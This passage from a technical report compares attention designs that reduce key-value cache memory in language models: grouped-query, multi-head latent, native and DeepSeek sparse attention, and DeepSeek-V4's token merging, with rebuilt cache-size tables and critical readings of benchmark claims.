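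The memory saved also depends on how the cache is divided among chips. Meta runs its largest Llama 2 models on eight GPUs and divides them by head. MQA would need a copy of its single set of keys and values on each GPU, so it would store eight sets in all, as many as GQA-8. In general, the number of copies of each set is the number of chips divided by the number of key-value heads, rounded up. On Meta's machines, GQA-8 therefore used no more cache memory than MQA would have, and it produced slightly better models. Meta considered dividing the cache by request, as Pope and colleagues had done, but judged that this could complicate the service and only works when there are more requests than chips.

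Multi-query and grouped-query attention (GQA) helped developers with different quality requirements. After 2019, developers who could accept a slightly worse and possibly unstable model could use multi-query attention to shrink the cache by a factor equal to the number of heads. Those who could accept no loss had no reliable option until GQA, which shrank the cache by a factor of eight in a 64-head model. Counting the two designs as a single step, from the original design to GQA-8, avoids the arbitrary choice and gives the same total of three doublings as both extreme cases above, but it leaves the series with three intervals instead of four.

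### From publication to wide use

MQA spread slowly, probably in part because few people needed it yet. The earliest large models known to have used it, AlphaCode and PaLM, date from 2022, more than two years after Shazeer's paper. The saving becomes important only when contexts are long or batches are large. Shazeer timed his models on 128 tokens, and Pope and colleagues saw no noticeable benefit from MQA in a benchmark with 60 tokens of input and 20 of output.

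GQA spread much faster. Meta announced Llama 2 about two months after Ainslie and colleagues published their paper, and used GQA in the versions with 34 and 70 billion parameters. Mistral-7B also uses GQA, according to *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024), and so does Alibaba's Qwen2, according to *Sparse Query Attention (SQA)* (2025). By 2025 GQA was common enough that *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) kept it in its analysis, while leaving out MQA because of the loss in accuracy. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes GQA as the choice of most modern language models, though only in passing and without a count.

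Several teams had reached the same idea, which makes its quick adoption less surprising. The Falcon team developed it at the same time under the name "multigroup" attention, and Ainslie and colleagues credit Markus Rabe with another independent version. AlphaCode used it even earlier, with 24 query heads and four key-value heads in its 9-billion-parameter model, and 48 and 16 in its 41-billion-parameter model. DeepMind's researchers chose these numbers to give each part of the divided model its own key-value head, and did not present the arrangement as a new design.

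GQA is hard to date. The test's rule, read literally, would date it to early 2022, when AlphaCode became the first public description with results from a trained language model. But DeepMind's researchers compared MQA with ordinary attention only in the model with about a billion parameters, which has a single key-value head, so they did not measure the savings or drawbacks of grouping. The first usable measurement is from 2023. GQA therefore came either a little over two years after MQA or about three and a half, depending on which date is used.

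Dating the methods by adoption would distort the series more. MQA would move to 2022 and GQA would stay in 2023, which would shrink the interval to about a year. Progress would then seem to have accelerated, even though the research took just as long.

MQA is also still in use. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient model designs, lists it among the widely adopted methods, alongside GQA and multi-head latent attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes running latent attention during decoding in an "MQA mode", in which all heads read the same stored vector.

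## Storing one compressed vector per token: multi-head latent attention

Multi-query and grouped-query attention save memory by making heads share keys and values. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) instead stores one short vector per token in each layer, and each head can derive its own key and value from that vector. DeepSeek introduced MLA in May 2024 with its model DeepSeek-V2 and kept it in DeepSeek-V3.

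### What the model stores

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations. Each layer has 128 heads and receives every token as a vector h of 7,168 numbers. It multiplies h by two learned matrices:

c = W_DKV h (512 numbers)

k_R = RoPE(W_KR h) (64 numbers)

The cache holds only these two vectors. The first, c, is the compressed or "latent" vector, and W_DKV is the down-projection that produces it. The second, k_R, is a small key that carries the token's position. RoPE stands for rotary position encoding, the method that writes the position into it. Head i then has the following key and value:

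kᵢ = [W_UK,i c ; k_R] (128 + 64 numbers)

vᵢ = W_UV,i c (128 numbers)

The semicolon means the two vectors are joined end to end. Each head has its own pair of up-projections, W_UK,i and W_UV,i. The layer compresses its queries in a similar way, but only to save memory during training.

With 128 heads of 128 numbers, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while MLA stores 576. Such strong compression is less surprising than it looks, because ordinary attention computes all 32,768 numbers from the 7,168 in h, which makes them highly redundant. MLA compresses h to 512 numbers plus the position key, and the model learns during training what to keep in them.

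### Decoding without rebuilding the keys

The small cache would be of little use if the chip had to rebuild 128 keys and values for every earlier token at each step. It can avoid this by changing the order of multiplication. Suppose every vector is a single number, the query is 3 and the head's key matrix is 5. The score for a stored number c is 3 × (5 × c). The chip can compute 3 × 5 = 15 once and multiply each stored c by 15. For real vectors, the same step is

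q · (W_UK c) = (W_UKᵀ q) · c

where q is the part of the query without position. On the left, the chip multiplies every stored vector by W_UK. On the right, it transforms the new query once, from 128 numbers to 512, and compares the result directly with the stored vectors. Values work the same way:

Σⱼ wⱼ (W_UV cⱼ) = W_UV (Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ)

The head averages the stored vectors and then applies W_UV once. Engineers say the query absorbs the key matrix, and the output matrix can absorb W_UV in the same way.

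After absorption, all heads read the same stored vector, as in MQA. Su Jianlin, lead author of the paper that introduced rotary encoding, describes MLA in *The Road to Transformer Upgrades* as ordinary multi-head attention during training and a form of MQA during decoding.

Each head now needs 4.25 times as many multiplications per stored token as an ordinary head, with 576 for the score and 512 for the average instead of 128 for each. The chip usually has the capacity for this because its arithmetic units would otherwise be waiting for memory. According to *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, MLA with 128 heads performs about 256 operations per byte loaded, compared with about one for ordinary attention. That is close to the 295 an H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. If the model processes two new tokens at once, as some methods for faster decoding do, arithmetic becomes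 the bottleneck.

MLA does not provide this benefit during training. *Compressed Convolutional Attention* (2025) reports that training with MLA takes about as much arithmetic for attention as the original design. According to *Virtual Head Attention* (2026), MLA also requires specially written code for decoding.

### Why the position needs its own key

Rotary encoding groups the numbers in a query or key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the dot product of a query at position 10 and a key at position 7, most of the rotation cancels and leaves only the difference of 3, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are.

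The rotation gets in the way of absorption. If the layer rotated the keys it derives from c, the score would be

q · (R W_UK c)

where R is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. The query would have to absorb R as well as W_UK, and R differs for every distance. As Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Economical Inference*, point out, no single merged matrix can then do the job. With 131,072 earlier tokens, each head would need 131,072 versions of its query, or the chip would have to rebuild the keys after all.

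DeepSeek solved this by leaving position out of the compressed vector and putting it in a separate key, k_R. All heads share this key, and the model stores it already rotated, so it needs no up-projection. It takes up a ninth of the cache.

### Rebuilding the published comparison

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's cache with those of two models that use GQA, all at 16 bits per number. The totals can be calculated from the models' dimensions.

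| Model | Layers | Numbers stored per layer | Bytes per token | Relative to DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (MLA) | 61 | 512 + 64 = 576 | 70,272 | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B (GQA-8) | 80 | 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 | 327,680 | 4.66 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B (GQA-8) | 126 | 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 | 516,096 | 7.34 |

Zhao and colleagues print 7.28 for LLaMA, but their own totals give 7.34.

DeepSeek-V3's cache per token is 7.34 times smaller than LLaMA's because MLA stores 3.56 times fewer numbers per layer than GQA-8 and the model has 2.07 times fewer layers. For Qwen, the per-layer factor is also 3.56, and the factor for depth is 1.31. The number of layers is a separate choice from MLA, and a 61-layer model with GQA-8 would store 249,856 bytes per token. The saving due to MLA should therefore be counted as a factor of 3.56, or 1.8 doublings. In the 80-layer baseline example, MLA would cut the cache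 at 131,072 tokens from 43 GB with GQA-8 to 12 GB.

MQA would store only 256 numbers per layer, less than half as many as MLA. Whether MLA is an advance therefore depends on its quality.

### The 93.3% figure and other large reductions

The savings are much larger relative to ordinary attention. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives a reduction factor of 57 for DeepSeek-V3, and lecture slides from Tsinghua University give 71. The slides' factor is higher because it is based on keys of 192 numbers instead of 128, which makes the ordinary cache larger. Both factors also depend on the number of heads, because adding heads enlarges the cache in ordinary attention but not in MLA. With 64 heads of 128 numbers each, the factor would be 28.

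The often quoted 93.3% cache reduction for MLA, a factor of about 15, comes from DeepSeek-V2. It doesn't match the savings over either of the obvious baselines. At DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, MLA saves 72% compared with GQA-8 and 98% compared with ordinary attention.

Fewer layers and lower precision can account for the difference. At 8 bits per number, DeepSeek-V3's cache takes up 35,136 bytes per token, according to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026). That is 93.2% less than LLaMA-3.1 405B needs at 16 bits, but MLA contributes only a factor of 3.6, while fewer layers contribute a factor of 2.1 and lower precision a factor of 2. This does not establish how DeepSeek arrived at 93.3%, but that figure is unreliable as a measure of MLA alone unless its baseline and precision are known.

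Ji and colleagues' headline result shows the same problem. They cut the cache of Llama-2-7B by 92.19%, combining a factor of 3.2 from converting the model to MLA with a factor of 4 from 4-bit storage. Storing the original model's cache at 4 bits saved 75% by itself and barely changed the score on LongBench, a test with long texts (27.5 against 27.4).

### Does MLA match GQA with a smaller cache?

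*TransMLA* (2025) proves that MLA can represent everything GQA can with the same cache size, and some things GQA cannot. GQA copies each stored key to several heads, which is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix of zeros and ones. MLA uses a learned matrix instead. The proof does not guarantee that training will find a better solution.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes MLA's performance as comparable to that of ordinary attention, but the ablation studies it lists, which test one component at a time, cover other parts of the model. Two outside teams trained models of each design from scratch. The table gives perplexity averaged over several text collections, where lower is better.

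| Comparison | GQA | MLA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, 183 million parameters | 42.52 | 40.29 | −5.2% |
| Same, 433 million | 30.14 | 28.23 | −6.3% |
| Same, 876 million | 25.29 | 24.93 | −1.4% |
| Same, 1.47 billion | 21.07 | 21.20 | +0.6% |
| *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, 2.9 billion | 14.14 | 13.73 | −2.9% |
| Same, with gating | 13.81 | 13.64 | −1.2% |

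In the first four rows, MLA's advantage seems to disappear as models grow. The larger models in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) do not fit that trend. The researchers rescaled MLA's compressed vectors, which lowered its perplexity, so their version may have been better tuned. But when they added a gate, a learned filter on the attention output, GQA improved more than MLA and the gap between them shrank by more than half.

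Benchmark results are just as mixed. MLA scored higher than GQA in Liu and colleagues' test (58.75% against 57.89%) but lower in the 1.47-billion-parameter comparison (59.1% against 60.2%). Small design choices can matter as much as the choice between MLA and GQA. At 876 million parameters, enlarging MLA's position key from 32 numbers to 48 raised its average score from 56.7% to 57.8%.

*GLM-5* (2026) reports that MLA with 576 stored numbers could not match GQA-8 with 2,048 when trained with Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights. MLA caught up after the matrices of different heads could update at different scales.

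In *Transformer Upgrade Path* (2025), Su says MLA is probably the best full attention design when training and inference resources are equal. His experiments suggest that the likely reasons are its wider heads, its partial use of rotary encoding and its sharing of numbers between keys and values.

There is fairly good evidence that MLA matches GQA with a much smaller cache, provided the training method suits it. The evidence that it produces better models is weaker, because MLA does better than GQA in some tests and worse in others.

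### Converting existing models

Ji and colleagues also tested whether a trained model can be converted to MLA. They removed the rotation from most of each key, compressed the remaining key and value matrices, and then trained the model further on 0.3 to 0.6% as much data as its original training used. The table shows the change in average score on six reasoning tests, in percentage points.

| Original model | Cache cut by 68.75% | By 81.25% | By 87.5% |
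|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters, GQA | −1.19 | −2.41 | −3.28 |
| 360 million, GQA | −1.72 | −2.69 | −4.59 |
| 1.7 billion, ordinary attention | −1.17 | −1.28 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion, ordinary attention | −0.71 | −0.61 | −1.26 |

Larger models lost less, but the 7-billion-parameter model's LongBench score still fell from 27.4 to 24.4 at the strongest compression. These results probably understate how well MLA can perform, since the models were not trained with compressed vectors from the start. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing most of the rotation lowered performance by 0.83 points before any compression.

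A conversion also has to compete with simpler methods. *MLAfication* (2026) measures the speed of a GQA model in twelve settings. Converting it to MLA with a 512-number vector made it 1.01 to 1.55 times as fast. Keeping GQA and storing its cache at 8 bits made it 1.09 to 1.50 times as fast.

### Rivals that are easier to divide among chips

MLA has the same weakness as MQA on large machines. If operators divide the heads among several chips, each chip must keep and read a full copy of the compressed vector. Liu and colleagues calculate that each chip reads the following number of bytes per stored token and layer, at 16 bits and a head dimension of 128.

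| Design | 1 chip | 2 chips | 4 chips | 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-8 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 512 |
| MLA | 1,152 | 1,152 | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Grouped latent attention, two vectors | 1,152 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| Multi-head low-rank attention, four vectors | 1,152 | 640 | 384 | 384 |

On four chips, MLA loses its advantage over GQA-8. Dividing the cache by request avoids the copies, as it does for MQA, but chips may then sit idle when requests differ in length.

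In *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, Zadouri, Strauss and Dao proposed grouped latent attention, which splits the compressed vector in two and assigns each half to half of the heads. With the same total cache as MLA, their 1.47-billion-parameter model had slightly lower perplexity (21.16 against 21.20) and a higher benchmark average (60.0% against 59.1%). They also tested grouped-tied attention, in which one stored vector serves as the value and as half of the key. At the same cache size, it did better than both, with a perplexity of 20.82 and an average of 60.2%.

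Liu and colleagues' own design lets all heads use four smaller vectors and adds up the results. It reached a perplexity of 13.67, against 13.73 for MLA, and decoded long contexts about 2.8 times as fast when they divided its work among four chips. *GQLA* (2026) uses one set of weights that can run either with grouped keys and values or in absorbed form, depending on the hardware.

*Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) claims a smaller cache and better performance for a design that builds keys and values from products of short vectors. Liu and colleagues' comparison does not show an advantage over MLA. In the configuration they analysed, tensor product attention stores a third more than MLA, and its perplexity was higher, at 13.99. The two designs that store less than MLA by their formulas are MQA and multi-matrix factorization attention, which shares one wide key and value among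 all heads. These had the highest perplexities of all the designs tested, at 14.31 and 14.32.

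## Attending to fewer tokens: trainable sparse attention

The designs covered so far make each token's entry in the cache smaller, but the model still reads the entries of all earlier tokens at every step. Sparse attention skips most of them, because many tokens in a long text get so little attention weight that leaving them out barely changes the output.

Those tokens are hard to identify without reading every key, so every sparse design needs a fast way to guess where the large weights are.

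Many earlier methods added such a guess to a model already trained with full attention, which may depend on many small attention weights. Yuan and colleagues cite a measurement in which the 20% of tokens with the largest weights accounted for only 70% of the total. A model that already skips tokens during training can adapt by concentrating its attention on fewer of them. Xiu, Tang and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse*, when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while letting each query attend to only 1% of the tokens. The model's attention became more concentrated, and it scored higher with sparse attention than the version fine-tuned with full attention.

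### How Native Sparse Attention works

Yuan and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, published Native Sparse Attention (NSA) in February 2025. For each new query, an NSA layer runs attention three times, over different versions of the earlier text:

1. Compression. A small neural network turns each block of 32 tokens into one compressed key and one compressed value. A new block starts every 16 tokens, so neighbouring blocks overlap. The query attends to all the compressed blocks, which gives it a rough view of the whole text.
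2. Selection. The layer divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens and reads 16 of them in full. These always include the first block and the two most recent ones, and the layer picks the other 13 by score.
3. Sliding window. The query attends to the latest 512 tokens in full.

The layer then combines the three results:

output = g₁ × compression + g₂ × selection + g₃ × window

The factors g₁, g₂ and g₃ are learned gates between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the token's vector. The model can therefore give more weight to the window when finishing a common phrase, and to the selected blocks when recalling a name from much earlier.

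Scoring blocks for selection takes almost no extra computation, because compression has already produced an attention weight for every compressed block. Each 64-token block gets its score from the weights of the compressed blocks that overlap it. With 65,536 tokens in the cache, the layer reads about 4,096 compressed entries, 1,024 tokens from the selected blocks and 512 from the window. The total is about 5,632, or 8.6% of what full attention would read.

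Reusing these weights also solves a training problem. A tiny change in a block's score usually doesn't change which blocks are selected, so selection alone provides no gradient for improving the scores. In NSA, however, the compressed blocks also contribute directly to the output, so ordinary training improves their keys, and better keys produce better selection scores.

Yuan and colleagues gave each of the three parts its own keys and values to keep the model from relying too heavily on the window. Nearby words are so useful for predicting the next one that the model might otherwise hardly learn to use the rest of the text.

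### Why it reads whole blocks

A GPU loads neighbouring data much faster than data scattered through memory, and its matrix units work best on whole blocks. It therefore reads 64 consecutive tokens faster than 64 scattered ones. The method loses little accuracy if important tokens are usually close together. Yuan and colleagues plotted the attention weights of a model with full attention and found that nearby keys often had similar weights.

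Quest loses much of its saving when heads share keys and values, because each head picks its own tokens. NSA instead adds up the scores of all heads in a group, so they all read the same 16 blocks. In Yuan and colleagues' model, 16 heads share each set of keys and values, so each selected block is loaded once for all of them.

Standard attention software loads the queries of several neighbouring tokens together and compares them all with the same keys. This did not suit NSA, where neighbouring tokens may select different blocks, so Yuan and colleagues wrote new code that loads the queries of all the heads in a group for one token instead.

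Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA) is another 2025 design that lets each query attend to a few blocks. Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, calculated that MoBA would pick relevant blocks more reliably if the blocks were smaller. Small blocks run inefficiently on GPUs, so the researchers wrote special code to handle them. They also applied a short convolution to the keys, which mixes each key with its neighbours. With these changes, models trained from scratch matched full attention.

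### The 27-billion-parameter comparison

Yuan and colleagues trained two 27-billion-parameter models, one with NSA and one with full attention. Both used grouped-query attention with 64 heads and four sets of keys and values. They trained both models on 270 billion tokens in texts of 8,000 tokens, then trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens.

On nine general benchmarks, NSA averaged 0.456 and full attention 0.443. NSA scored higher on seven of the nine, with its largest gains in reading comprehension (0.545 against 0.503) and school mathematics (0.520 against 0.486). It did slightly worse on one test of general knowledge and one of programming.

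These results provide little evidence about the effect of skipping tokens, because most of the questions are short. Yuan and colleagues left other sparse methods out of this comparison because most questions fit within those methods' local windows, where the methods are equivalent to full attention. NSA's advantage may partly come from extra parameters. Based on the model's published dimensions, its two additional sets of key and value matrices add nearly 200 million parameters, about 7% of the 3 billion that the model uses for each token. In describing the experiment, Yuan and colleagues do not mention enlarging the full-attention model to match.

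LongBench is a better test because its texts are long. Yuan and colleagues also applied four existing sparse methods to it, limiting each to 2,560 tokens per query, about as many as NSA attends to on average in a 32,000-token text.

| Method | How it chooses tokens | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| H2O | Deletes tokens from the cache as it goes | 0.303 |
| InfLLM | Scores blocks without training | 0.383 |
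| Quest | Scores blocks without training | 0.392 |
| Exact top tokens | Computes every score and keeps the highest | 0.423 |
| Full attention | Uses all tokens | 0.437 |
| NSA | Learns to select during training | 0.469 |

The exact method saves few reads because it must read every key to find the best ones. It is a useful comparison because no method that selects tokens by their scores in this model could choose more accurately. It still scored 0.014 below full attention, so exact selection did not fully make up for the lack of sparse training.

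NSA's lead over full attention comes mostly from a few tasks. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, NSA scored 0.437 to full attention's 0.350 on one set and 0.356 to 0.305 on another. It was slightly worse at summarising government reports. The researchers also excluded parts of LongBench on which every model scored poorly.

The last comparison used competition mathematics. After both models had trained on 10 billion tokens of worked solutions, the NSA model solved 12.1% of the AIME 2024 problems within 8,192 tokens, against 4.6% for full attention. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the scores were 14.6% and 9.2%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 12.1% and 4.6% correspond to about 3.6 and 1.4 solved problems. The scores are averages over 16 attempts per problem, but the set is too small to show that sparse attention makes models better at mathematics.

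NSA did at least as well as full attention in all three comparisons, which is fairly good evidence that it did not make this model worse. I would not read the gains as a general advantage of sparsity, because the comparisons cover only one pair of models, which may differ in size.

### Measured and calculated speedups

At 64,000 tokens, Yuan and colleagues' NSA code ran 9.0 times as fast as full attention in the forward pass, which computes a model's output, and 6.0 times as fast in the backward pass, which computes how training should change the weights. They measured this on Nvidia A100 chips, with both versions written in the same programming language. The figures cover only the attention operation.

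Yuan and colleagues calculated the often quoted 11.6-fold decoding speedup by counting how many tokens' worth of cache each method reads per step and assuming that decoding time is proportional to the amount read.

| Tokens in the cache | Read by full attention | Read by NSA | Expected speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 4.0 |
| 16,384 | 16,384 | 2,560 | 6.4 |
| 32,768 | 32,768 | 3,584 | 9.1 |
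| 65,536 | 65,536 | 5,632 | 11.6 |

The selected blocks and the window always take up 1,536 tokens, but the number of compressed entries grows with the text. At 131,072 tokens, the same formula gives 9,728 reads and a factor of 13.5. The factor cannot exceed 16, because the query reads one compressed entry for every 16 tokens.

The speedup for the whole model is smaller. If attention takes 70 to 80% of decoding time at 64,000 tokens, making attention 11.6 times as fast makes the whole model 2.8 to 3.7 times as fast.

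### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DeepSeek's next main model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, uses a simpler design called DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) instead of NSA. DSA keeps multi-head latent attention and adds a small component, the lightning indexer, which scores every earlier token. The attention layer then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* defines the score of an earlier token s for the current token t as

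I(t,s) = Σⱼ w(t,j) × ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s))

The indexer has several small heads, numbered j. Each head computes its own query q and weight w from the current token. All heads share one key k, computed from the earlier token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If two heads have weights 0.6 and 0.4 and dot products 2 and −1, the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2.

This takes much less compute than the main attention because the indexer has few heads with short vectors and can run at 8-bit precision. It still scores every earlier token, so the compute it needs keeps growing with the length of the text.

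Unlike NSA, DSA picks individual tokens, although Yuan and colleagues had warned that loading scattered tokens wastes the hardware's capacity. Latent attention probably reduces this waste. In decoding, all 128 heads read the same stored vector, so each loaded token serves 128 queries at once, whereas it would have served only 16 in the NSA experiment. The vector is also larger, at 1,152 bytes compared with 640 for a key-value pair in that experiment.

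DeepSeek built DSA into an existing model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, in two stages:

1. Warm-up. The model kept using full attention, and DeepSeek froze everything except the indexer. For each token, it added up the attention weights of all heads and scaled them so that they summed to one. It then trained the indexer to produce the same distribution. This took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.
2. Sparse training. The layers began to use only the 2,048 selected tokens, and the whole model adapted to this over 15,000 steps and 943.7 billion tokens. The indexer kept learning to match the attention weights, now only among the selected tokens.

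The loss that measures the mismatch between the indexer's distribution and the attention weights is called auxiliary because it is separate from the model's main objective of predicting text. During sparse training, DeepSeek trained the indexer only on this auxiliary loss and the rest of the model only on predicting text.

### Did the model get worse?

DeepSeek compared V3.2-Exp with V3.1-Terminus, which had gone through the same final training procedure, and found no substantial loss on short or long tasks. Users of ChatbotArena, where people vote between anonymous answers, gave the two models nearly equal ratings. On AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long texts, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher. It also did better on several measures of Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories.

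This comparison is less controlled than the NSA experiment. V3.2-Exp had trained on about 946 billion more tokens than the model it started from, more than three times as many as Yuan and colleagues used to pretrain their model. The extra training may have hidden a loss due to sparsity. To rule that out, DeepSeek would have had to train V3.1-Terminus on the same tokens with full attention, and it reports no such run. The comparison does show that, with a long additional training run, a developer can switch a large model to sparse attention without making it noticeably worse.

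Xiu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, tested the indexer by running V3.2-Exp on long texts and comparing the indexer's selections with the tokens that had the highest attention scores. On average, only about 60% matched. Some of the mismatch may be unavoidable, because the indexer picks one set of tokens for all heads, and different heads may need different ones. However, two ways of calculating the match gave similar figures.

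Choosing better tokens can help. In a Llama model limited to 2,048 tokens per head, Xiu and colleagues varied the share of selected tokens that truly belonged to the top 2,048. Scores rose with that share until they levelled off. They attribute V3.2-Exp's good results despite its 60% share to the model's enormous size, but did not test that explanation. The missed tokens may also have had weights too small to matter much.

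DeepSeek estimated serving costs by benchmarking its deployed service on H800 chips, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. It published the results as curves of cost against position in the text, and reports a significant speedup for long contexts. The curves reflect its optimised software as well as the change in attention, so they do not measure the effect of DSA alone.

At 131,072 tokens, selecting 2,048 cuts the main attention's reads by a factor of 64, but the indexer still has to read its own key for every token. A rough estimate from the model's dimensions is that total reads fall by a factor of only about 4.2 if both caches use 16 bits per number.

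### An approach that had failed before

DSA's success is somewhat surprising, because Yuan and colleagues had tried a similar approach before choosing NSA. In a model with 3 billion parameters, they gave each token extra queries and each block a representative key, and trained these with an auxiliary loss to predict how much attention each block would get. The model predicted its training text less well than the one with NSA. Yuan and colleagues concluded that auxiliary losses add overhead and often make models worse, but seven months later DeepSeek used one to train its main model.

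The most important difference is probably timing. V3.2's indexer learned from an already trained model, which stayed frozen until the indexer could select tokens reasonably well. When a model is trained with selection from the start, early selections are poor, and the attention weights the selector should match are still changing. Yuan and colleagues mention starting with 1,000 steps of full attention, but only for another method, which scored blocks without trained parameters.

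The two attempts also predicted different things. The trial averaged attention over a whole block, which could hide one important token among many unimportant ones, whereas DSA scores each token separately. DeepSeek also separated the indexer's loss from the main model's, so the indexer had no direct influence on how the rest of the model learned. Yuan and colleagues do not say whether they did the same.

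The approach also may not have failed as badly as it seemed. The trial compared training losses, which can reveal small differences, while DeepSeek compared benchmark scores. A model could have a slightly worse loss and still get nearly the same scores.

No published experiment separates these explanations. Shen and Shen (2026), in *Gated Sparse Attention*, offer some evidence that an indexer can also work in a model trained from scratch. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens.

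| Measure | Full attention | DSA-style indexer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText-103, lower is better | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| Perplexity on C4, lower is better | 7.82 | 7.79 |
| Average of five benchmarks | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| RULER, a long-text test, at 32,000 tokens | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens | 31.7 | 36.8 |
| Decoding time at 128,000 tokens | 1 | 0.12 |

The two designs are practically equal in quality, but the test was not demanding. The training texts were only 4,000 tokens long. If the sparse model selected 2,048 of them, the paper's default, it skipped only about a quarter of all query-key pairs during training. At 128,000 tokens both models did badly, so the difference between them means little.

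DeepSeek trained its next model, DeepSeek-V4, in the same order that had worked before. The smaller version trained on a trillion tokens with full attention before DeepSeek warmed up the indexer and switched to sparse attention. The larger version started with an even longer period of full attention.

### Why the cache does not get smaller

NSA and DSA reduce reads and arithmetic but not the size of the cache, because a token skipped at one step may matter later. A model summarising a contract may skip a clause on page 3 for thousands of steps and then need its exact wording. Neither method can predict this, so both keep every token in the cache.

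H2O, which deletes tokens, scored lowest of all the methods in Yuan and colleagues' LongBench comparison. It was applied without sparse training, so the result does not prove that deletion must fail, but it illustrates the risk.

Both designs make the cache a little larger. NSA stores an extra compressed entry for every 16 tokens, which adds about 6%. DSA stores an indexer key alongside each latent vector. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, estimate in *DeepSeek V4 in vLLM* that a V3.2-style cache would take up 83.9 GiB for 1,048,576 tokens at 16 bits. With 61 layers, that is 1,408 bytes per token per layer. The latent vector takes up 1,152 of those bytes, which leaves 256 for the indexer key, so the key adds 22%.

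In the 80-layer baseline example with GQA-8, NSA would reduce the reads at 131,072 tokens from 43 GB to about 3.2 GB per step, but the machine would have to store nearly 46 GB. Neither design reduces the stored size of the cache, though both greatly reduce how much data is read at each decoding step.

### Merging tokens in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released previews of two V4 models on April 24, 2026, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion. Both accept contexts of a million tokens. At that length, a V3.2-style cache stored at 16 bits would not fit on an H100.

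V4 shrinks the cache by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens and discarding the originals. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two kinds of layers, which alternate through most of the model.

Layers with Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) store one entry for every four tokens. The layer computes a vector of 512 numbers for each token. Each entry is a weighted average of eight vectors, four from its own group of tokens and four from the group before, and the model learns how to set the weights. Each of the 512 numbers has its own weights, so an entry can draw some numbers mainly from one token and others mainly from another. An indexer then scores the entries, and the layer reads the 1,024 highest-scoring ones in V4-Pro or the top 512 in V4-Flash.

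Layers with Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merge every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens then become about 8,000 entries, few enough for the layer to read them all without an indexer.

A token cannot use a merged entry that contains later tokens, because that would reveal the text it should predict. Merged entries therefore give it no access to the earlier tokens in its own unfinished group. Both kinds of layers keep the latest 128 tokens unmerged so that it can attend to them directly.

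V4 also uses each entry as both key and value, so it doesn't have to store them separately. But rotary position encoding rotates the keys, so the shared entry would carry its absolute position into the output. The layer corrects this by rotating the output back according to the current token's position, so that an entry's position affects the output only through its distance from that token.

### How much V4 saves

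The cache sizes can be calculated from these dimensions, at 16 bits per number.

| Design | Bytes per token and layer | Bytes per token, 61 layers | At 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-8 | 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 | 249,856 | 262 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,152 + 256 = 1,408 | 85,888 | 90 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 30 CSA layers | (1,024 + 256) / 4 = 320 | 9,600 | 10.1 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 31 HCA layers | 1,024 / 128 = 8 | 248 | 0.3 GB |

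V4-Pro's cache takes a total of 9,848 bytes per token, and V3.2's takes 8.7 times as much. The vLLM developers get the same ratio. DeepSeek puts V4-Pro's cache at 10% of V3.2's, and the calculation at equal precision gives 11.5%, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the design.

Precision matters more for DeepSeek's other comparison, in which V4's cache is about 2% of one with GQA-8. There the GQA-8 cache uses 16 bits per number, while V4 stores most numbers at 8 bits and its indexer keys at 4. At equal precision, the figure is 3.9%. The 50-fold reduction therefore consists of three factors:

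- A factor of 4 comes from storing one vector of 512 numbers instead of GQA-8's 2,048.
- Merging contributes a factor of about 6.3. It would be almost 8 without the indexer's keys.
- Lower precision contributes a factor of 2, which GQA-8 could also get by storing its cache at 8 bits.

V4-Flash needs only 7% of V3.2's cache. It merges tokens at the same rates as V4-Pro but has 43 layers instead of 61.

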